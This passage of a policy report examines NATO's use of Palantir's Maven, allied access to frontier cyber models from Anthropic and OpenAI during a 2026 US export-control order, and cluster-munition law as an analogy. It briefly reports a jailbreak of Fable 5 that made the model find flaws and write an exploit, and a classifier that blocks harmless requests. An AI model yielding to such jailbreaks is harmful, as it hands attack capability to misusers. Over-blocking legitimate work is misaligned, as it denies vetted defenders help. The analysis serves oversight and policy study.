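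SHAPE says that it tested the platform extensively over the year, including in exercises. Its announcement describes tests of only two functions, helping to write an exercise's storyline and simulating the enemy's responses. Those tests matter to a training centre, but they reveal little about whether Maven can distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones. SHAPE may have tested that too, and it would have good reason to hide the error rates from Russia, but it could still disclose who ran the tests and which functions they examined.

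Some reports omit the word "technical" and describe Maven as fully operational. The omission matters because a system can meet its technical requirements before its users have learned when to distrust it. SHAPE treated the finding as a step towards installing Maven in all its subordinate headquarters.

The system also keeps changing. Maven is a platform that can run many AI models, including, according to SHAPE, those of the French company Mistral and the American company Meta. David said his colleagues had built and deployed more than 50 applications on it during 2025. He expected hundreds of people across the alliance to be writing new ones by the end of 2026. DIANA has also helped choose ten outside prototypes from 425 submissions. NCIA's June finding is not evidence that a target-ranking tool written in September works. NATO has not said publicly which new models or applications need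 a fresh test, or who can approve them.

### Who controls NATO's copy

Allied Command Operations wrote the requirements and NCIA holds the contract, so NATO's own bodies set the working rules. The six principles for responsible AI apply to both bodies, but NCIA announced the purchase and SHAPE announced the system's readiness without mentioning the principles or the review board. NATO may have carried out the risk assessment that its AI strategy requires, but it has not published one for Maven.

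David says that Maven complies with two NATO standards, STANAG 4774 and STANAG 4778. These cover security labels and the way software binds them to data, not the accuracy of an AI model. But they support a useful safeguard. Allies can limit how NATO uses the intelligence they supply, and NATO staff build those limits into the software. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the team's head of AI, gave the example of a commercial image that an ally marks "not for targeting". Maven then keeps the image out of its targeting workflows, he said in AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*.

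That is much safer than an instruction in an email, which an officer might forget. But someone still has to attach the right tag, and Lubecke did not say whether a language model's summary of the image would inherit it. NATO could enforce oversight rules the same way, by tagging each model version with the uses it has passed tests for and having the software block target suggestions from any version without the right tag.

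NATO has documented less about testing and evidence. All the tests it has announced took place inside the alliance, and it has not named an outside evaluator or described any right for a member to repeat them. David says NATO owns all its data, keeps it in its own data centre and controls every software update. Fiona Bradley of Palantir says the alliance owns the software as well. Neither says whether NATO's engineers can read the source code. Patrick Moreau calls Palantir's product a "black box", but he helped design a competing system at the French company Thales and so has an obvious interest in describing it that way.

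David also praises Maven's access controls, which determine who may see what. Someone investigating a mistaken strike would need other records, such as the model version, its suggestion and what the officer saw before approving it. AFCEA says transparency and accountability are built into the platform but doesn't describe any logs. NATO has not said publicly how long it keeps any logs, or whether an ally whose soldiers were involved in a strike could read them.

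The two announcements also don't specify who must approve a target. Lubecke told AFCEA that machines have to communicate directly with each other and that "the human can only get involved when they have to", though people would keep some power to change the outcome. He was describing where warfare is heading, so his remark is poor evidence of how SHAPE approves targets today. But if people are to step in only when necessary, someone has to define when that is, and a NATO rule on human decision-making would be a natural place to define it.

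It is clearer, at least in outline, that the NATO commander has the power to suspend the system. A member state can restrict the data it supplies and tell its own units to disregard the results, but it cannot stop the headquarters from using Maven for everyone else.

NATO has not announced any duty to tell the allies when Maven fails. This gap matters more as other armed forces buy the same product, since a fault that Polish engineers find could also exist in SHAPE's version. Palantir is probably the only organisation in regular contact with all the users. NCIA's contract could require the company to pass on warnings about such faults, and may already do so, but the contract is not public.

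### Poland buys, Germany and France decline

Poland signed its five-year contract for Maven, worth about $300 million, on 27 November 2026. The defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, promised that the Polish armed forces would hold all the encryption keys, servers and data, and that an authorised person would always make the decisions. Palantir would have no remote access, according to Defence24's *Poland turns to Palantir* (2026). No independent technical review has publicly confirmed the ministry's assurances. The minister said he would have chosen a Polish supplier if one had offered comparable software.

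In Germany, by contrast, Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who heads the military's cyber defence, told the newspaper *Handelsblatt* in April 2026 that he did not expect any contract with Palantir for now. His forces were interested in what the software could do, but he found it "simply inconceivable at the moment" to give industry staff access to the national database (Burger, 2026, *Germany's military shuns Palantir for now, cyber chief tells Handelsblatt*).

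Daum's objection rests partly on his understanding, reported by the German business blog Xpert.Digital, that Palantir employees operate the software at NATO. Bradley disputes this, saying NATO personnel operate it. Palantir responded to Daum that customers can install and run its software without company staff on site, according to osna.fm's *German Military Rejects Palantir, Pivots to Domestic and European Tech*. Both sides may be partly right. In August 2025 the Joint Warfare Centre said the system's developers included Palantir engineers and a growing number of NATO experts. Engineers who build or repair a tool may see sensitive data even if they never operate it in a mission.

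Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's business in Britain and Europe, says that customers decide whether Palantir employees help them, and that any who do are citizens of the customer's country and hold its security clearance. That is a reasonable answer for Poland, but it is less clear what it means for NATO, where a cleared engineer from one member state could be working on data from another.

France is developing its own command platform, Arcadia, and tested it during a NATO exercise in 2026. General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the French army staff, asked whether France should "adopt Maven blindly" or look for other solutions. In July, France and Germany agreed to explore developing their own defence software, according to Calea Europeană's *Ar fi stupid să nu-l folosim* (2026).

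Among other allies, Denmark, Finland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden use some Palantir software, though not all of them use Maven. The Dutch want a European alternative by 2028. Britain signed a three-year agreement with Palantir in 2025.

Maven can affect countries that decline to buy it. German and French units under NATO command could receive orders based on Maven's analysis, and officers from both countries already work with it. A German general commands the Joint Warfare Centre, which tested the software, and NCIA addressed its letter of June 2026 to a French general at SHAPE. Germany and France therefore have a strong reason to ask for the test results even though they are not customers.

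### What "no kill switches" leaves open

In October 2026 Ukraine reported that terminals for Starshield, a military satellite service that runs on SpaceX's Starlink network, had stopped working on fast-moving platforms, which made it harder to intercept Russian drones. According to TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*, Ukrainian and European officials suspected a political motive because the restrictions appeared after President Trump demanded that Ukraine stop attacking Russian refineries. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that the US military and ultimately the president decide any limits on the service. Trump denied responsibility.

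Mosley tried to reassure Palantir's customers that week. "There are no kill switches," he told Reuters, and neither Palantir nor the US government could "reach in and switch it off". The claim is plausible for the core software, because Maven runs on computers inside NATO's own data centre and, unlike a satellite service, does not rely constantly on the supplier's network. But Exame's *Palantir diz que não pode desligar IA que desenvolveu para operações* (2026) points out that this is the company's assurance, not an independent technical finding.

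Even if Mosley is right, a supplier can weaken a system without switching it off. NATO controls which updates it installs but depends on Palantir to write them. If Washington ordered the company to stop, Maven would probably still work the next morning. But Palantir's engineers would no longer fix security flaws, and the accreditation board might eventually have to remove the software from the classified network. NATO might also have nobody who knows how to connect new sensors and weapons to Maven.

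NATO's own staff could take over some of this work. Mosley says customers can operate the software independently, and many already do. But David's team at SHAPE had only eight people in mid-2026, with plans to double, and he intends to retire in early 2027. NCIA and other commands have more engineers, though NATO has not published evidence that they could maintain Maven alone.

The AI models inside the platform are a separate weak point. A company that provides a model from its own computers can withdraw it, which it could not simply do if NATO held its own copy. A later move to the planned shared cloud would also give the cloud's operator some power to interrupt the service.

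Mosley told *The Times* that Palantir would be on every screen in SHAPE's operations centre, and that in a war with Russia the common picture and the choice of targets would depend on it. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but if he is right, officers would struggle to replace it at short notice. They could presumably go back to the older systems that feed Maven, but they would then have to do by hand in hours what the software is said to do in minutes.

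NATO could test much of this. It could disconnect a copy of Maven from every Palantir service and run a two-week exercise without the company's engineers, during which NATO staff would try to repair a simulated security flaw. Inspectors with access to the source code could look for expiring licences or hidden remote connections. On the last day, officers could switch Maven off and try to finish the exercise without it.

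If Palantir discovered that an update had made Maven confuse ambulances with troop carriers, it could not withdraw the update from NATO's servers without a remote switch. It would have to warn NATO, and somebody there would have to act at once. When a supplier has less control, the allies have a greater need for a duty to report failures and for an officer on every shift who can stop the software.

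### Upgrades, standards and the missing rival

ECFR's argument that whoever defines the standards controls the upgrades applies indirectly to Maven. Every connected system and new application has to fit Palantir's ontology, although no committee has made it a NATO standard. Lubecke says his team wants to offer that data structure to the rest of the alliance. If enough allies accept, it could become the common standard in practice without any government ratifying it. A competitor would then have to copy Palantir's structure or persuade thousands of users to rebuild their tools, while Palantir could change the underlying software first and leave everyone else to adapt.

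ECFR doubts that Europeans can rely on Washington never to exploit such a position. It notes that the United States temporarily suspended intelligence and military assistance to Ukraine in March 2025, the same month NATO completed the Maven purchase. It suggests modelling shared military software on Linux, the open-source operating system that many companies adapt while a foundation maintains the core. If Washington refused such an arrangement, ECFR would have the EU build a separate architecture with Canada, Norway, Britain and Ukraine, despite the high cost.

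The argument for choosing Maven is that NATO needed a system that worked. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads the NATO command responsible for modernisation, said in 2026 that he knew of no real competitor to Palantir, according to ERR's *NATO tippjuht*. He told European companies that they had to offer something useful within months or years, not in a decade. NATO's top commander, the American general Alexus Grynkewich, has also said he has not yet found anything else that combines such diverse data as flexibly.

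The European timetables support them. France hopes to field a version of Arcadia by mid-2027. Germany wants to deploy a platform from 2027, and its shortlist does not include Palantir. Reuters' *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence* cites a person familiar with the matter, who said the candidates would not match Palantir but should deliver about 80 per cent of what Germany needs within a year. If NATO had waited for either country's system, it would have had none for at least two years, at a time when its officials were warning that Russia could be able to launch a large attack by 2029.

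This is a good argument for buying Maven in 2025, but a weaker one for relying on it indefinitely. Vandier himself wants open systems that let allies switch or rotate suppliers. NATO has made a start by letting companies from France, Germany, Finland and Britain add their products to Maven. That makes the added tools easier to replace, but the underlying platform is still Palantir's. To leave the platform, NATO would need its data, ontology and applications in a form that another company's software could use. NATO has not disclosed whether the contract guarantees this.

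The allies' different choices of software may force them to agree on common rules. The German army is stationing a brigade in Lithuania, and Helsing, a German company, says it could supply that brigade with a first version of its own intelligence software within months. Neighboring Polish forces will use Maven, as will the NATO headquarters above both. If one program marks a convoy as a confirmed target and the other marks it as a possible one, commanders will need to know what each label means and which tests support it. Palantir cannot decide this for its competitors, so the allies would have to agree on the labels and tests themselves.

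## Allied access to Claude Mythos and OpenAI's cyber models

NATO runs Maven on its own servers, but it depends on Anthropic to host Claude Mythos. Within hours of receiving a letter from the US government in June 2026, Anthropic cut off every customer's access to its newest models. Some allied agencies were still waiting for access after the restrictions ended. By November NATO was also a heavy user of a similar service from OpenAI, another American company.

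### Mythos reaches some of the allies

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model finds unknown flaws in software and can write code that exploits them. Because this ability can help attackers break into networks as well as help defenders repair them, Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It offered Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations, most of them American, through its Project Glasswing programme, according to the Indian newspaper Business Standard. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence for the United States, was reportedly one of the first organisations given access, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*. Britain was one of the few other countries able to evaluate the model early.

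Banks, regulators and governments outside the United States presumably ran much of the same software as their American counterparts. Many asked for access to Mythos, or at least a briefing on what it had found.

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would extend the programme to 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Business Standard, citing the *Financial Times*, named 14 of the countries. Eight belong to NATO: Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. NATO itself received access, according to the same report, which did not specify which part of the alliance would use the model. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was also to join.

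Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them an attack could affect more than 100 million people. That is a sensible way to protect the public, but it left large gaps in allied access. For example, Poland and the Baltic states were not among the countries named.

### The order of 12 June and its reversal

On 9 June Anthropic released two products built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

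Three days later, Anthropic received an export-control order, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

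On 26 June Lutnick wrote again and allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. The list included more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. The exemption also covered those partners' foreign employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A French engineer at an approved American company could therefore use Mythos 5 in late June, but the French government could not.

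The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 had returned only to the approved American organisations, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes continuing talks with the government about access for other domestic and international partners. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement, according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine.

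### Which models the allies lost

Press reports often refer to "Mythos" without giving the version, which makes it hard to tell which model each ally had. Lutnick's order covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but did not mention the older Mythos Preview. According to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*, some of the roughly 200 Glasswing organisations kept the preview version, including Dragos, an American industrial security company. ENISA had been about to join Glasswing but learned it could no longer have access.

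| Model | Who had it before 12 June | After the order | In early July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Glasswing organisations, including some in allied countries | Some kept it, but Australian agencies lost access and ENISA's invitation lapsed | Australian agencies had not regained access |
| Mythos 5 | A small number of Glasswing partners | Nobody outside Anthropic | More than 100 American organisations, while international partners waited |
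| Fable 5 | The general public | Nobody outside Anthropic | Users worldwide |

Australia is not a NATO member, but it is one of Washington's closest intelligence partners. Its security agencies had received a preview model about two weeks before the order, according to Information Age. They lost access to it even though the order did not mention that version. Techzine infers that Anthropic assessed each organisation separately, but the company did not explain its criteria. Because the letter threatened criminal penalties, Anthropic may have gone further than the order required and withheld Preview from some foreign agencies as a precaution.

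Anthropic reportedly gave NATO access to Mythos a week before releasing Mythos 5, so the alliance probably had Mythos Preview. Anthropic's statements of 12 and 30 June do not mention NATO, and press coverage of the order does not establish whether the alliance lost its access or got it back. The experiences of Dragos and ENISA show that either outcome was possible. If NATO did lose Mythos, it could still have used Anthropic's other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, which the order did not affect.

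### How answering a question became an export

Export controls usually apply when a company sends goods, software or technical information abroad. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately by sending it an "is informed" letter, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, a separate "deemed export" rule covers some transfers inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner in California, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country.

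Under the order, a German officer posted to NATO's major command in Norfolk, Virginia, would be a foreign national, even if she worked beside an American colleague on the same network. The definition excludes foreigners with permanent residence in the United States. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, it also includes organisations not incorporated in the United States, so it presumably covers allied ministries.

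It is doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export, because the user never receives the source code or the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it.

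The government could reply that access lets a rival copy the model through distillation, which means asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review compares this to the way a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule exempts that version, so it seems inconsistent to treat a model's answers more strictly.

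Lutnick's choice of legal authority was also strange. One of the two provisions he cited concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but he applied it to foreigners from every country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Members of Congress had already questioned the order's basis in a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office published. Lawfare, however, considered the government's legal framework at least plausible.

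The weakness of the government's case does little to protect allies' access, because a company facing criminal penalties will usually comply first and leave the dispute to the courts, as Anthropic did. A favourable judgment six months later would not help an ally that lost access to a model during a cyberattack.

Indirect use can also fall under an export control. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns companies to look for internal tools that send requests to a restricted model automatically. NATO would need a similar inventory, because an analyst might use a program without knowing that it relies on Mythos, or that it will switch to another model when Mythos is unavailable. The second model could make different mistakes, so NATO should test it before an emergency and record when any switch happens.

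### Was the danger real?

Lutnick gave no reason in his first letter. Anthropic later learned that the government had seen a report by Amazon researchers who had used a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities.

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic described the result as a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could find. In a fuller account on 30 June, it acknowledged that Fable 5 had also produced code to exploit one of the flaws. But the company had tested several weaker models, and all of them could produce the same exploit. It also trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, and said that this blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. However, the classifier also flags harmless programming requests more often.

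Anthropic had a commercial interest in minimising the problem, but its claim about weaker models is specific enough for others to check. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

The US government may have had a more serious reason to act, as Engadget reported that US authorities were worried a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. Anthropic did not address this in either statement. A stolen login to Mythos 5 would be more dangerous than a narrow jailbreak of Fable 5, because Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. It would also justify acting before an investigation was finished, but it would not explain why the government barred all foreigners from Fable 5 as well.

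Allies had little basis for judging any of this. Britain had some evidence of its own because its government's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. Other allies had only the company's public account and a letter that gave no reasons.

A common measure of jailbreak severity would help, and Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same work. An alliance could adopt a similar scale and agree in advance which score justifies a suspension. But it would want its own testers to do the scoring, since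 a supplier has an incentive to be lenient when scoring jailbreaks of its own models.

### What the allies objected to

Allied complaints were more about dependence on Washington than about the jailbreak. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes European frustration as the US government moved between export controls and wider access. Germany and others had sought access to Mythos since April. European governments also worried that they could lose access again if American political priorities changed, according to IBTimes UK's *Why OpenAI And Anthropic Have Suddenly Become NATO's Most Powerful New Weapons*.

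US messages to allies were hard to reconcile. Around the time of the Ankara summit in July, the State Department urged every ally to adopt trusted advanced AI, according to the Slovenian report *Umetna inteligenca v središču varnostnih razprav na prihajajočem vrhu Nata*. An ally that had done so in early June could have lost access to its newest model by mid-month. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026), leaving open whether anyone had considered allies' interests.

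Moving to another American supplier would not solve the problem. In late June OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the US government's request, and told the government who they were. It did so without any public export-control order, though it said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

The European alternative is to build comparable models at home. Helsing and Mistral, for example, have a partnership on military AI. In November 2026, *Europeanising NATO*, a brief from the Estonian think tank ICDS, argued that European allies must be able to use advanced models without the United States. This would reduce American leverage, but it could be expensive and make allies less secure. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model. If that is true, an ally that relied only on a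 weaker European model would miss some flaws that its enemies could find first.

### OpenAI and NATO's cyber defenders

On 17 November 2026, during a NATO technology conference in Izmir, OpenAI announced that it was working with the NCIA. The arrangement gives what the company calls NATO's "core institutions" access to its cybersecurity models through Daybreak, a programme for vetted defenders. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, authorised work includes reviewing software, investigating suspicious activity, confirming vulnerabilities and testing repairs.

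NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month. A token is a fragment of text, very roughly three-quarters of an English word, so 300 billion tokens is around 225 billion words. The total includes everything the models read and write, and an AI program that searches for flaws may read the same code many times. NATO would need more than 90,000 people to read it all, each reading 250 words a minute for 160 hours a month. Since people can't read every exchange, human oversight would have to rely on checking samples, setting automatic alarms, and requiring a person's approval before the software changes anything important on a network.

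The figure measures use, not how many flaws NATO found. Results from other Daybreak users are encouraging. ENISA and CERT-EU, which protects the EU's institutions, reviewed 27 software projects with several frontier models, including OpenAI's. The software's maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95 per cent of them, so the models raised few false alarms among those cases. The result does not show how many real flaws the models missed, and it does not measure the performance of OpenAI's models alone.

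The Polish team CERT Polska provides a better example of human supervision. It used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in the operating system of MikroTik network equipment. Its researchers directed the search and tested the findings on real devices. The manufacturer then released patches, and CERT Polska confirmed that the patches stopped the attacks it had seen.

OpenAI also supported Crossed Swords, an exercise organised by the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence. The 2026 exercise had a new training stream in which participants built, deployed and evaluated AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps with limited supervision. Participants used Daybreak and worked alongside the agents, with an emphasis on human oversight. This is useful practice because officers can see an agent go wrong before they rely on one. OpenAI says the agents were for "cyber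 operations", which could include attacks as well as defence, but it does not say which tasks they performed or how often people had to step in.

### Which safeguards belong to whom

OpenAI controls admission to Daybreak and sets the safeguards around its models. The programme began with three tiers, and the most capable model required additional identity checks and safeguards, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Launches Daybreak to Challenge Anthropic's Mythos in Cyber Defense*. OpenAI says in a press release that it is "fully committed" to NATO's principles for responsible AI, but this promise is weaker than a contractual duty to meet a particular test.

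NATO's own safeguards start with accreditation and the six principles. The NCIA can also decide which staff may use the models and whether a person must check a repair before it is installed. It could add further duties to its agreement with OpenAI, and may already have done so.

The public announcement leaves out much of what an ally would need to know:

- which model versions NATO uses, and whether it must approve a new one
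- whether the models run on classified networks
- how long OpenAI keeps NATO's requests, and who can read them
- who can suspend the service, and with how much notice
- whom OpenAI or the NCIA must tell if a model fails

In March 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that a possible deal would cover all of NATO's networks. A spokesperson corrected him, saying the company was considering only unclassified ones, according to Techzine's *After Pentagon deal, OpenAI sets its sights on NATO*. In November, neither side specified where the models were running.

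Record-keeping may be the hardest point to settle. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks and stop misuse. That helps investigators, but a month of requests from the NCIA could amount to a list of unpatched vulnerabilities in NATO's defences. NATO would want logs for its own investigations, but with as few copies as possible on a company's computers.

The NCIA's head, Dylan Browne, said experience with the models would help the agency "evaluate competing solutions" and make informed purchases. This suggests NATO does not yet regard OpenAI as its permanent supplier, so the alliance may still have some bargaining power.

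### A company's terms as a third set of rules

A military that uses a hosted model must follow the company's terms of use as well as its own country's law and any alliance rules that bind it. The company can enforce its terms itself by training the model to refuse certain requests, blocking others with a classifier, or closing the customer's account.

These terms can affect an operation in progress. If a NATO analyst asks Fable 5 to examine malicious code during an attack, the classifier might misclassify the request as an attempt to build a weapon and pass it to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless because it prefers inconveniencing legitimate users to missing a dangerous one. It tells users when this happens, but NATO might still prefer a different balance for analysts it has already vetted.

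In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over the more basic question of whether a company should limit what a military does with its model. Anthropic thought the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause did not provide enough guardrails, and wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and the White House publicly barred it from federal use. Lawfare called the label legally dubious. OpenAI soon emerged as an alternative supplier, and its talks about NATO's networks became public in March.

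The Pentagon reasonably argues that elected governments answer for military decisions and that a commander cannot rely on a supplier that may forbid a lawful mission. But a company may know better than its customer when a model is too unreliable for a task, and the law may not yet forbid a use that most citizens would find alarming. A company's limits are also weak protection for allies, because the company can change them and because a ban on mass surveillance of Americans, for example, does not protect Belgians.

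Even the US government did not apply one rule consistently. The NSA reportedly used Mythos despite the Pentagon's label. Parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 in June amid the same dispute, according to a headline in the trade publication Nextgov. If agencies of one government can end up with different access to the same model, so can NATO's 32 member governments.

### One contract for the alliance?

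The NCIA could probably negotiate one set of terms for NATO's own bodies. It already buys software for them, and defensive cyber work is a good place to start because every member wants NATO's networks repaired. Extending the terms to the members' armed forces would be harder. OpenAI already deals with the cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland, with ENISA, and with Ukraine's digital ministry. If each has its own contract, a company that discovers a serious fault may owe them different duties.

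A shared contract could fix that while letting each government set stricter limits for its own staff. It could require the company to warn every user at the same time, announce new versions in advance, and keep an older version available while allies test the replacement. The contract would probably have to exclude targeting and offensive operations, where national laws differ more and the United States would insist on "any lawful use". A government that wanted a model for those purposes would negotiate separately.

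Companies may resist a contract that automatically admits all 32 members. Each additional user adds a login that an enemy could steal, and Anthropic has so far chosen Glasswing organisations one by one. Small members also have fewer people to vet staff and watch for misuse. The NCIA could offer to run a common access service with its own identity checks, but a member would then depend on the NCIA as well as on the company.

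The more serious problem is that no contract with Anthropic or OpenAI can bind the Commerce Department. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, a law firm's analysis of Lutnick's letter, advises customers to settle in advance who pays if the government intervenes again and whether government-imposed safeguards count as a material change to the service. It also suggests requiring suppliers to disclose pending or threatened export-control actions. This is sound advice, but suppliers can't give much warning if they first hear of an order when it arrives, as with the one that came at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon.

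NATO could ask Washington for a standing licence. Lutnick's letter of 26 June is a useful precedent because it exempted named organisations and their foreign employees. A similar letter, written before the next emergency, could cover the NCIA and the members' cyber agencies. Australia and Britain already have exemptions for some defence trade with the United States. Washington could revoke the licence, but it would have to decide to cut off NATO specifically, whereas in June allies lost access as a side effect of a rule against all foreigners.

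The other option is to put a copy of the model on NATO's own servers, as with Maven, which Palantir says it cannot switch off remotely. Neither an export order nor a company's decision would then stop the copy from running. But NATO would first have to obtain the weights. According to Harvard Law Review, access to weights is probably a release of technology, so the Commerce Department would have a much stronger legal basis for requiring a licence. The company would also have to trust NATO to protect the model from hostile intelligence services, which would want to steal it, and NATO would need to request a newer model within months.

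## Cluster munitions and AI targeting aids under different national laws

A shared contract can bind a supplier, but each ally must still obey its own law. NATO has faced this problem for years with cluster munitions, which most members have banned and others keep ready for use. Allies have had to work out how far a state may help another do something it may not do itself, and a shared targeting system raises the same question.

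### A weapon that 23 allies ban

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives over a wide area. Many of these fail to explode and can kill people years later, as landmines do. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026). Of the victims whose status was recorded, 87 per cent were civilians.

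The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in Dublin in 2008, prohibits its parties from using, making, stockpiling or transferring these weapons. They must also never "assist, encourage or induce" anyone else to do so. Unlike a NATO standard, the treaty allows no reservations. It has 112 parties, including 23 of NATO's 32 members. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* lists the other nine as the United States, Turkey, Greece, Romania, Poland, Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Five of these, the United States, Poland and the Baltic states, also did not join the A Coruña declaration on military AI.

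During the negotiations, several governments feared that the ban on assistance would make it hard to fight beside allies who kept the weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* explains that they worried about routine activities in joint operations. For example, an officer who helps plan an air campaign might be assisting a cluster attack without handling the weapons.

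Article 21 was the compromise, and its third paragraph lets parties "engage in military cooperation and operations" with states that might use the weapon. Under the fourth paragraph, a party still may not acquire, stockpile, transfer or use cluster munitions itself, or expressly request their use when the choice of munition is "within its exclusive control" (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, 2010). The article also requires each party to tell such allies about its own treaty duties and make its best efforts to discourage them from using the weapon.

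Governments disagreed about whether the permission to cooperate overrides the ban on assistance. The Monitor's *Interoperability and the Prohibition on Assistance* (2011), a factsheet by campaigners' researchers, lists at least 17 parties and signatories that considered deliberate help still forbidden. Eight were ambiguous, and Australia, Canada and Britain disagreed. The ICRC argues that the article should be read as a whole, so that the permission to cooperate does not cancel the duty to discourage the use of cluster munitions.

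### Planning, transit and requests for fire

The Australian defence department allowed its personnel to help plan an operation that might involve a cluster attack, and to supply intelligence and logistics for it. Montenegro also held that taking part in planning was not in itself assistance. Human Rights Watch (2024) considers it banned to take part in planning or to agree to rules of engagement that allow an ally to use cluster munitions.

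Ireland made a distinction that is more useful for AI. It considered deliberate assistance unlawful, but its legislation protects people from prosecution if their help was unintended or only remotely connected to the attack. An ally that feeds data into a shared system usually has only a remote connection, at least until it learns how others use the results.

Transit caused a more concrete dispute. In December 2008 the United States told Afghanistan that it read "military cooperation and operations" to cover moving cluster munitions through a party's territory, and storing and even using them there. It withdrew its stocks from Norway and Britain in 2010, but leaked American cables indicated that it might still keep some in Germany, Italy and Spain, according to Human Rights Watch (2024).

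In July 2024 a German television investigation reported that American cluster shells had travelled from a US depot at Miesau, in western Germany, through Poland to Ukraine. A US Army spokesperson confirmed it. German law forbids moving cluster munitions into, out of or through the country, yet Germany's defence minister said he could not confirm that the shells had been there. An ally that hosts another's computers could likewise be responsible for its territory but unable or unwilling to find out what is on it.

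Whether a request for fire breaks the treaty depends on who chooses the ammunition. Suppose a British patrol under attack calls an American battery for support. If the patrol asks only for fire and the American officer selects cluster shells, Britain has not expressly requested them. If a British officer controls the choice and asks for cluster shells, Britain breaks the treaty. A British officer might also ask for cluster shells by name while the American can still refuse. The fourth paragraph does not clearly cover that case, because the choice is not exclusively British. British ministers told Parliament that their troops could "facilitate operations" in which a partner might use the weapon.

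The Dutch government was more cautious. It promised to urge its partners not to use cluster munitions, and to attach national caveats if a mission's rules allowed their use. Members of parliament could inspect those caveats in confidence before troops left. With the caveats, the operation's commander would know in advance what Dutch forces could not do, which is more helpful than a general statement of principle.

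These arrangements seem to have kept allies working together. Westminster Brief's *Cluster Munitions Convention* reports that a British minister told the House of Lords in June 2025 that British forces had operated effectively with all allies since 2010, including in combat, though this is a government's judgement of its own policy. Human Rights Watch, which criticises the permissive readings, also reports no confirmed use of cluster munitions by any party to the treaty since 2008. The treaty's record on assistance is less certain, because assistance is harder to detect than use.

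Allies were much less successful at sharing evidence. American officials claim that fewer than 2.35 per cent of the bomblets in the shells they gave Ukraine fail to explode, but they classify the test data. The Cluster Munition Coalition cites historical failure rates of 6 to 14 per cent. A shell with 72 bomblets would leave about two unexploded at the American rate and as many as ten at the highest historical rate. A government deciding whether to let such shells cross its territory could not check the American figure.

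### Lithuania leaves

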